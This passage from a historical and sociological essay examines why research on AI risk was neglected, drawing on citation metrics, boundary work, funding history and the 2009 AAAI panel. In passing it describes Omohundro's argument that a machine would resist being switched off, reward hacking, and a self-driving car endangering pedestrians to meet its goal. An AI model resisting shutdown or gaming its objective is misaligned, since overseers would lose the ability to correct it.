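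Both results depend on cutoffs that somebody had to choose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a "beauty coefficient", B, which they calculated for 22 million papers. Let $c_t$ be the citations a paper gets in year $t$ after publication, and let $t_m$ be the year in which it gets the most. Draw a straight line from the citations in year 0 to the peak. For each year, take the amount by which the paper falls short of the line, divide by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

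$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t + c_0 - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}$$

Suppose a paper gets 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 10 citations in years 0 through 5. A straight line from year 0 to the peak in year 5 rises by two citations a year.

| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
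| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The results add up to B = 13. A paper that climbed steadily from 0 to 10 would score 0. Year 4 has the largest shortfall, which makes it the awakening year. It adds less to B than year 3 because the paper received two citations that year.

The highest score in the data is 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption by Herbert Freundlich that awoke in 2002. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so how rare sleeping beauties are depends on the chosen cutoff. They also found that revivals usually come from other fields, which supplied at least three quarters of the citations for about 80 percent of the 1,000 highest scorers.

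That pattern would suit AI risk, which people outside computer science took up first. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how closely parts of the 1960 article match the forum's discussions of AI risk. But nobody appears to have calculated B for Wiener's article or Good's 1965 paper to test whether either is a sleeping beauty. Neither is among the 15 top scorers that Ke and colleagues list, which rules out only an extreme value. Their data also end in 2011, before Bostrom's book and the open letter.

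Anyone who runs the test will have to be careful with citation counts. Mir and Ausloos counted citations of a 1980 paper by Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, and found 45 in one database, 93 in another and 205 in a third. The paper is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, but not by Garfield's own, which include an author's citations of himself. Citation counts also measure attention, and Stent's point was that geneticists had not ignored Avery's work, so a premature result need not be a sleeping beauty.

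### Which steps were missing in 1965?

Applying Stent's criterion to AI risk does not require citation data. The argument that a superintelligent machine would escape control has roughly four steps. The table compares the support for each step when Good wrote and when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

| Step | 1965 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can match people at most intellectual tasks | Programs that played checkers and proved simple theorems | Neural networks that recognized images and learned video games, but nothing general |
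| Such a machine can design a better one, and so on | Good assumed it | Bostrom analyzed how fast it might happen, but nobody had shown that it would |
| Its purpose can differ from what its makers want | Wiener's examples and Samuel's concession | Machine learning researchers routinely wrote a machine's goal as a formula, and knew that it could miss what they meant |
| It will resist correction | Good's condition that the machine be docile | Arguments that almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running |

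In 1965 the first two steps of Good's argument were premature by Stent's definition. No accepted result connected a checkers program to a machine as capable as a person, or such a machine to an intelligence explosion. A computer scientist who set Good's paper aside behaved much like the geneticists of 1944.

The third step was not premature, since Wiener had tied it to a working program and Samuel agreed that a wrong purpose gives a wrong result. It resembled Avery's discovery only in that nobody could do much with it, because it came without a problem that researchers could solve.

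The fourth step is the hardest to explain with Stent's idea of prematurity. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing nearly any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to protect itself, since it is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off. The argument relies on the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Good was an expert on that theory and had written about rational decisions in 1952. The steps from this accepted theory to Omohundro's conclusion were simple, but for decades hardly anyone took them. Lack of interest explains the delay better than prematurity does.

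By 2014 the first step had stronger support, and the networks that Samuel had set aside as an exception had become the leading method in AI. The second step was still a conjecture when many AI researchers signed the open letter of 2015. Geneticists, by contrast, accepted Avery's conclusion when Hershey and Chase supplied the missing link.

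## Separating AI research from science fiction

Embarrassment may partly explain the lack of interest. Machines that turn on their makers had been a stock theme of fiction long before Turing's broadcasts, and a researcher who worried about them in public risked sounding like a novelist. Sociologists have studied how scientists distance themselves from people they don't want to be associated with.

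### Gieryn on boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line around science in practice, whereas philosophers have long looked for the feature that distinguishes science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he used the term "boundary work" for describing science selectively so that certain people or activities fall outside it. He identified three purposes for which scientists do this and gave a historical case of each.

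One purpose of distinguishing science from other fields is to expand scientists' authority. In Victorian Britain, the physicist John Tyndall wanted more money and teaching posts for scientists, who competed with the clergy and engineers for public respect. He described science as practical and based on observed facts when comparing it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when comparing it with engineering.

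Scientists also use boundary work to expel rivals. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Anatomists and their allies replied that phrenology was too vague to test and that phrenologists appealed to popular opinion over expert opinion. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association would not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists later absorbed some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without accepting Combe as a scientist.

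The third purpose is to protect scientists' autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that university research was basic science and that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales and espionage. But when the panel discussed funding, it stressed how much American technology owed to basic science.

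Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and they emphasized whichever quality helped them at the time.

Boundary work differs from the resistance Barber described because it disputes a person's standing rather than the truth of a claim. When Samuel answered Wiener in *Science*, he went through the argument and said where he thought it failed. He could have skipped the argument by calling it science fiction. People often dispute both the claim and the person's standing. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's theory of the cerebellum, and also objected to letting an ignorant public judge phrenology. Excluding someone can also be the right decision, as with phrenology, which was wrong.

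### A field on the border of respectability

AI researchers had an unusually insecure scientific reputation to defend. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He added that AI researchers reacted by "folding the cloak of Science about us", while in private they were proud of exploring weird ideas. If he was right, the scarcity of published work on AI risk is weak evidence of what researchers thought about it, because machines taking over the world is the kind of idea they would have discussed only in private.

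The insecurity lasted for decades. In *Thinking science with thinking machines*, Hoffman (2015) describes two AI labs he observed between 2004 and 2007 in the same American computer science department. One built programs that reason by analogy and relied mainly on federal grants. The other worked on information search and had close ties to companies. Each lab defined "real" AI in a way that excluded the other's work.

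Journalists made the problem worse. In November 1970, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) introduced readers of *Life* magazine to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push blocks around. The article attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years and have incalculable powers within months of that. According to the article, Minsky also said that nobody could simply unplug such a machine, because switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. People might survive only if the computers decided "to keep us as pets". The article thus presented Good's intelligence explosion to a mass audience as the opinion of a leading researcher.

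Minsky denied making the forecast and wrote a long rebuttal. In a study of old AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) collected other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, said that Darrach never saw the demonstration he described and that many quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said that Shakey could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. The denial is therefore believable, but Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

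*Life* printed the warnings about control alongside the forecast and the moon robot, so researchers who disowned the article disowned the warnings too. No evidence shows that this article frightened anyone away from the subject. But it gave researchers a good example of what might happen if they discussed superintelligence with a reporter, at a time when failed forecasts were already damaging the field's credibility.

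### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. Nobody on it came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The panel's instructions, which cited Good and Vinge, were to review concerns about the loss of human control.

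Panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had paused some of their experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that allowed the work to go on. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the AI panel shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility, but that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

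In 1975 the people doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves, whereas Horvitz and Selman attributed the alarm of 2009 to "lay people", futurists and science fiction writers. They noted that some panelists sensed "a perception of urgency by non-experts", fed by a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

A subgroup on pace, concerns and control reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and skepticism about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted attention to return to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Members still thought more research on verifying the behavior of complex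 systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was.

Much of this fits Gieryn's description. Attributing the worry to lay people and novelists left out Turing, Wiener and Good, who were neither. Horvitz went further in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), saying that technologists' ideas were "resonating in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture". Like Tyndall, he contrasted science with religion. The purpose was most likely to protect scientists' autonomy. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. Judging by the headline, the effort was not very successful as reassurance.

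The panel also treated the lack of evidence for two hypothetical dangers differently. Another subgroup discussed criminals and hostile governments using AI to build better malware and to study their victims. Horvitz and Selman wrote that to their knowledge this had not happened yet, but they still recommended research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". For loss of control, the panel used the lack of evidence as a reason to reassure people. A defender of the panel could fairly answer that malware already existed and superintelligence did not.

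### Was it just a technical judgment?

The panelists' skepticism may have been ordinary expert opinion that happened to suit the field's image. In 2009 a robot that could open a door and plug itself in was impressive enough to lead the *Times* story. The panelists had read Good's argument, and there was little more support than in 1965 for its central step, that a machine could design a better machine.

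Later events also favor the reading that researchers' opinions depended on the evidence. In his 2015 talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and said that many researchers changed their minds over the next five years as progress sped up. But he also remembered that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist, so their source affected how the panel received them.

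Weak systems and slow progress were good reasons to think that superintelligence was a long way off, but poor reasons to think it unlikely in the long term, which was the panel's subject. The interim report gives no time horizon for the "low likelihood" and little argument for it beyond the field's slow pace. Some panelists wanted research to find out how likely an intelligence explosion was, yet before anyone had done that research, the subgroup proposed telling the public that one was unlikely.

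There was also some disagreement behind the phrase "overall skepticism." David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, believed it inevitable that intelligent machines would design smarter versions of themselves, according to a newspaper report cited in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. The skepticism about timing was probably a sincere technical judgment, but the advice to reassure the public is better described as boundary work.

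### How much of the delay this explains

The panel met 58 years after Turing's broadcasts. For most of that time, no organized group was seeking jobs, grants or journal space for work on AI risk, so open exclusion can't explain the field's silence on the subject in the 1960s and 1970s.

The association with science fiction may have led some researchers to censor themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) offers four possible reasons for the shortage of technical writing on how AI could cause human extinction. One is that the idea first became popular as a "science-fiction trope", and that sensational media reports were "a deterrent for some academics". This is the opinion of two researchers in the field, not a measurement, and the other three reasons do not depend on stigma. For example, computer scientists had no custom of writing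 about the harm their work might do.

Stigma would also affect people unequally. Wiener and Good were famous enough to write what they liked, but a doctoral student looking for a job was not. A student who considered the subject and chose a safer one would leave no trace of that choice in the published record, so deterrence is plausible but very hard to measure. Stigma alone also cannot explain when recognition came, since the films had not gone away.

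### How the boundary moved

AI researchers included outsiders in their discussions before accepting the outsiders' conclusions. When the panel presented its findings at the field's main international conference, IJCAI (2009), all eight people on the program were panel members. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) describes a session at the same conference four years later, called "What If We Succeed?" and chaired by Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook. The speakers included Thrun, a recent AAAI president, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, the kind of outsider missing in 2009. Joanna Bryson, who also spoke, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

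Researchers also began to describe the danger in different words. In January 2015 two members of the 2009 panel, Horvitz and the new AAAI president, Tom Dietterich, published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). The article still placed AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction", but it also took up the problem behind them. A LessWrong post, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, quotes the main passage, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and the car might run over pedestrians to do it. Dietterich and Horvitz treated out-of-control superintelligence as the same kind of problem, a failure to instruct a machine correctly. Wiener had made this argument 55 years earlier, using a bottle factory as his example.

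Other researchers called this the problem of "control" or "alignment", meaning how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Defined this way, the danger does not depend on the system being malicious or conscious, and engineers could work on small versions of the problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into five technical problems. One of them is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

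AI researchers took up parts of the warnings about machine intelligence, much as scientists absorbed parts of phrenology without accepting the phrenologist George Combe as one of their own. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction from AI at length. The comparison with Combe is imperfect because many researchers treated Bostrom as a serious participant in the debate, though a 2016 dispute showed that others did not.

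In March of that year AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel and head of the Allen Institute for AI. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the 80 replies:

| Expected arrival | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
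| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Further off than that | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

In September, Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that "the people who should really know" mostly did not consider AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 percent of the survey replies as support for his view. He also quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

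The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was therefore counted among the unworried. They said the results could equally support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had asked about the danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That is better evidence than Etzioni's, although "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

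Etzioni apologized for the Trump comparison but held to his main point, that people should judge the risk from data. His view was milder than the article suggested. He told Inverse, a news site, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years. He and Russell disagreed mostly about how urgent the risk was. The article's boundary work was its claim about who was qualified to have an opinion.

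That claim became harder to make in May 2023, when heads of AI companies and prominent researchers signed the statement on extinction. By then some critics were already objecting to the ideology of the people who were worried instead of their credentials. In March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harms of existing AI systems, had responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They called the risks it described hypothetical and the focus of a dangerous ideology, longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They also argued that companies were already harming people with AI systems and should answer for it. Calling a risk speculative is a fair comment on the evidence for it. But critics are doing boundary work when they use the label as a reason not to examine the argument, or treat its proponents' ideology as a refutation.

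*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two sides as an "AI-Ethics community" concerned with immediate harms and an "AI-Safety community" concerned with existential threats, and says they argue on social media, at conferences and through public wagers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that some safety researchers draw a boundary too, by reserving the name of their field, openly or in effect, for catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that this could exclude people who approach safety from other directions, and could lead those who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures in general. Its review of mostly peer-reviewed research found much safety work on the practical problems of current systems.

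## Undone science and who pays for research on AI risk

Even a computer scientist who didn't mind the embarrassment of studying AI risk would have needed funding. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the military provided most of the money for AI research in the United States, and companies later provided a growing share. The sociological theory of undone science concerns what happens to research that sponsors have no use for.

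### What undone science is

Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, define undone science as research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that social movements or other civil society groups often think deserves more work. The sociologist David Hess, a coauthor, had used the idea to explain why activists who confront an industry so often find that the studies they need don't exist. Powerful people decide how most public and private money is spent, and research is expensive, so scientists tend to study what matters to those people. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, powerful people disagree with each other, and some research needs no grant.

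In one of their cases, people living next to refineries and chemical plants suspected that the fumes were making them ill, but little research tested this in a way they found credible. Activists began using "buckets", cheap devices designed in 1994 that collect air for a few minutes, to take samples when a plant flared gas or had an accident. Regulators usually sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. The activists had their samples analyzed by the federal government's own method, so they could rebut the charge that the buckets themselves had produced the chemicals. But officials and industry experts still rejected any comparison with the legal limits, because each sample covered only a few minutes. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, documented very high concentrations, Shell Chemical started its own monitoring program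 in 2002, but that program also measured long-term averages. Nobody studied how the short peaks affected people's health, which was what the residents wanted to know.

Research is undone when somebody wants it and scientists could make progress on it, but they don't do it. Undone science differs from what Frickel and colleagues, following the sociologist Matthias Gross, call "nescience", or unknown unknowns, because nobody can ask for research on a danger that nobody has thought of. It also differs from "undoable science". For example, critics of the chlorine industry argued that no government could ever test thousands of chlorinated chemicals one at a time, so a bigger testing budget would not help.

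AI risk was not an unknown unknown after Turing's broadcasts. It is debatable whether anyone could have made progress on it in the 1960s, since there was no superintelligent machine to test, though people could work on the theory. But the definition of undone science also requires that somebody want the research, and before 2000 only scattered individuals did. Good's 1970 proposal for an association came closest to an organized request. So research on AI risk was neglected for half a century, but it became undone science in the strict sense only when the Singularity Institute opened.

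### The argument from sponsors

A looser version of the theory doesn't need a movement. Applied to AI, it has three premises:

1. Sponsors largely decide what a field studies.
2. AI's sponsors, first military agencies and then companies, wanted machines that could do more.
3. Nobody with money needed research on keeping very capable machines under control.

If all three are true, such research would have gone undone however good the arguments for it were.

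AI's first sponsors were mostly private. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. IBM supported some early work until an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, places the shift to government funding in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. DARPA then provided most US AI funding into the 1990s.

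The second premise fits DARPA well. J. C. R. Licklider, who first ran the computing office, argued that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to direct their forces. But the first premise fits the 1960s badly, because DARPA left its main AI centers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon largely free to choose their own problems. A computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Someone there could probably have assigned a graduate student to Wiener's problem without DARPA objecting.

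This freedom shrank after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpieces were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving Army vehicle and a battle management system for the Navy. Applied work's share of federal AI funding rose from 58 percent in 1984 to 69 percent in 1988. By then DARPA would have been unlikely to fund a proposal to study the control of machines that did not exist, but researchers could also apply to agencies outside the Defense Department, which provided 27 percent of federal money for basic AI research in 1984 and 41 percent in 1988.

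Military sponsors may also want something close to safety. An article from Defense Media Network describes later DARPA funding for AI programs that can explain their decisions, which matters to anyone who must rely on them. Researchers also influence what sponsors ask for. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of American defense grant calls from 2007 to 2023, concludes that funding agencies and AI researchers set the agenda together, each enlisting the other.

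### What Britain's research council wanted

In Britain the main public sponsor was a civilian body, the Science Research Council. As applications for AI work increased, its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outside opinion. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, divided the field into three parts. He saw promise in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain and nervous system, but he thought the third part, building general-purpose robots to connect the other two, was failing and expected its funding to shrink. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is close to practical problems, and shows that the council steered this apparently independent report at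 the outset.

British AI had few resources in the following years. Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams (2024), and Donald Michie, who had started the Edinburgh work, was in a separate unit.

Lighthill's survey also shows how a sponsor could rule out research on AI risk without considering it. When some scientists wrote to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, he treated their letters as further evidence that the field made wild predictions. He also regarded speculation about anything beyond the end of the century as too uncertain to mention or to use in deciding what to fund. A sponsor following that rule would disregard Good's argument that unlikely events can matter if they are bad enough. The rule equally disadvantaged people who wanted to build a generally intelligent machine. Lighthill favored work with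 close ties to a practical use or to an established science such as psychology, and neither they nor the people worried about such a machine could offer those ties.

### Hardly anyone asked for the money

Sponsors can only turn down research that somebody proposes. The National Research Council's history describes many AI projects that DARPA started, cut or redirected, but no proposal to study loss of control.

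John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, predicted in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo for a discussion of ARPA's support, that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, but faster and more reliably. He thought people would be able to keep such machines from getting out of hand if they wanted to. But he added that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", since methods of control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. In the terms of Frickel and colleagues, McCarthy considered research on controlling such machines undoable for the time being.

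He may have been wrong about that, since Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself did not depend on knowing how intelligence works. But the memo is good evidence that at least one leading recipient of DARPA money wasn't waiting for permission to study the risk.

The wishes of sponsors probably explain why the subject did not grow before 2000, but they explain much less of why so few people started on it. A defender of the argument from sponsors could reply that researchers don't propose work they know nobody will fund. *Undone Science* gives some support for this kind of self-censorship. Joanna Kempner, one of its coauthors, and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities and found that unwritten rules blocked more work than formal bans did. Researchers usually learned the rules by watching what happened to a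 colleague who broke them. But in the same memo McCarthy said that much current AI work was misdirected, so he doesn't seem to have held back. Wiener and Good had also shown that thinking about the problem didn't require a grant.

### Where the money came from after 2000

The theory works better for the next 15 years, when some people wanted to do the research but couldn't get much money for it. At first they depended on private donors. In 2006, for example, Peter Thiel offered $100,000 to match donations to the Singularity Institute.

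*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, includes about $764 million of individually listed grants:

| Period | Listed grants | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | About $0 | Small private gifts, mostly too small to be listed |
| 2014–2019 | $128 million | Open Philanthropy becomes the dominant funder |
| 2020–2021 | About $59 million | Research shifts toward large neural networks |
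| 2022–2023 | $242 million | FTX's fund comes and goes, and governments arrive |
| 2024–June 2026 | $335 million | Government money takes the largest share |

(The figure for 2020–2021 is what remains after subtracting the other periods from the total.)

These are minimum figures. Open Philanthropy's own yearly totals for technical safety research rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, including the $30 million grant to OpenAI, and reached $81.7 million in 2021. The 2021 total is larger than all the listed grants for 2020 and 2021 combined. Estimates also depend on which spending is counted. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

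Most of the early money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. Tallinn had helped create Skype, and Open Philanthropy's main donors were the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk paid for a grant program in 2015. Frickel and colleagues name disagreement among elites as one way that undone science gets done. This case roughly fits, because the technology industry as a whole wanted more capable machines but some of its richest members were worried about them.

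Depending on a few rich people was risky. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, to AI safety between February and August 2022. His exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Company support could also disappear. In July 2023 OpenAI started a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling superintelligent systems and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after the team's two leaders left.

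Governments became the larger source of funding around 2023, according to the dataset, which lists $159 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute, $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, and $36.5 million from Canada. They funded work that donors had already shown could be done. The first standing groups were 10 to 15 years old when Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the field, and more than 18 when a government first gave large sums. Money therefore explains the field's growth in the 2010s better than its beginning. Even then, money did not always lead research. Interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in listed grants.

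### How big the field is now

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest based mostly on what funders publish about themselves, suggests that 2026 will be by far the largest year for private giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had moved $89 million toward reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, an increase of $177 million in half a year. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million during 2026, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million. Longview's increase and the two planned amounts total about $300 million, not counting Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder and was on course to more than double its giving. The total is rough because some money passes through two funders and plans can change. It also excludes what AI companies spend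 on their own safety teams, which outsiders cannot reliably add up.

The best recent estimate of staffing comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 people work as full-time technical researchers and 500 do other work such as policy. The equivalent estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. The analysis relies on guesses about what share of each organization works on safety, and one reader thought the total was much too low. Even if the true number were twice as high, the field would be small.

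### Does the risk now serve the industry?

Some critics now think AI companies welcome talk of extinction, whereas the argument from sponsors assumes they would rather not hear about it. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, whose executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, in his account, instead talk about a catastrophe that might happen one day, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can handle their own products. He points out that executives who called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, did not pause. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement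 on extinction and in the same speech praised the companies' voluntary rules.

O'Sullivan adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that philanthropic money draws young researchers to superintelligence and away from present harms. But he acknowledges that the early theorists clarified questions of control that later informed more practical safety work.

The industry cannot have invented the worry, since Turing and Wiener published it more than half a century before OpenAI was founded in 2015, but companies can still make use of an old idea. The May 2023 statement asked for no particular rule, so company leaders gave up little by signing it.

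A better reply is that many people who fear extinction want rules that would hurt the companies. Tallinn's funding priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches, and committees with veto powers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to avoid regulation, the companies should have found a bill about catastrophe acceptable. O'Sullivan's own examples also support this reply. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its strongest obligations on large, highly capable models, which the biggest companies build.

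The industry still uses the tobacco strategy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accuses it of casting doubt on AI's risks and saying there isn't enough evidence to act. It cites a policy article that called for evidence-based rules but did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Some companies emphasize distant risks, others downplay them, and some probably do both depending on the audience.

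The critics have a stronger case about who decides what safety researchers study. Companies built 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also reports signs that industry's dominance is already affecting the focus of safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including model safety. A researcher who might conclude that OpenAI should stop would probably have a better chance of getting funding from Jaan Tallinn.

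## Epistemic communities and the one that failed to form in 1972

Officials who don't understand a technical danger usually ask experts about it, and the political scientist Peter Haas tried to explain which experts they follow. In his theory, these experts have scientific standing, agree about the danger and want something done about it. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, spent five days at a villa on Lake Como discussing the dangers of their own work. They had scientific standing, but they did not form a lasting group.

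### What an epistemic community is

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. They may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. Values. They hold principles that give them a reason to act.
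2. Causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and so on what different policies would do about it.
3. Tests of validity. They agree on how to judge whether a claim in their area is true.
4. A policy aim. They direct their work at a common set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

Members of an interest group can share values without sharing causal beliefs. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This seems optimistic about experts. A whole discipline isn't an epistemic community, because its members share methods but not values. In his example, economists are a profession, while a subgroup such as the Keynesians might be an epistemic community.

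In Haas's account, epistemic communities gain influence when officials are uncertain. The officials can only partly estimate the problem's consequences, and often don't realize how little they understand until a crisis. They then ask for advice, and the specialists who answer can define the problem, narrow the options and even change how officials see their country's interests. Training and reputation give the specialists access and help keep rivals out. If members get posts in ministries or international bodies, their views can outlast the crisis. Haas was more interested in how much influence the advice had than in whether it was correct.

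The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term "epistemic culture" sounds similar but refers to the practices and instruments that scientists in a field use to produce knowledge. In a 1999 book she compared particle physicists, who work in huge collaborations around a single detector, with molecular biologists, who work in small laboratories. Every science has an epistemic culture, whether or not its members want anything from a government. Writers on AI safety sometimes apply both terms to the same people, as Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues did in a 2024 article on the field's epistemic culture. Shared online forums and forecasting habits are good evidence of a culture in Knorr Cetina's sense, but they don't show that the people who use them agree on a policy or that officials listen to them.

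### The ozone layer

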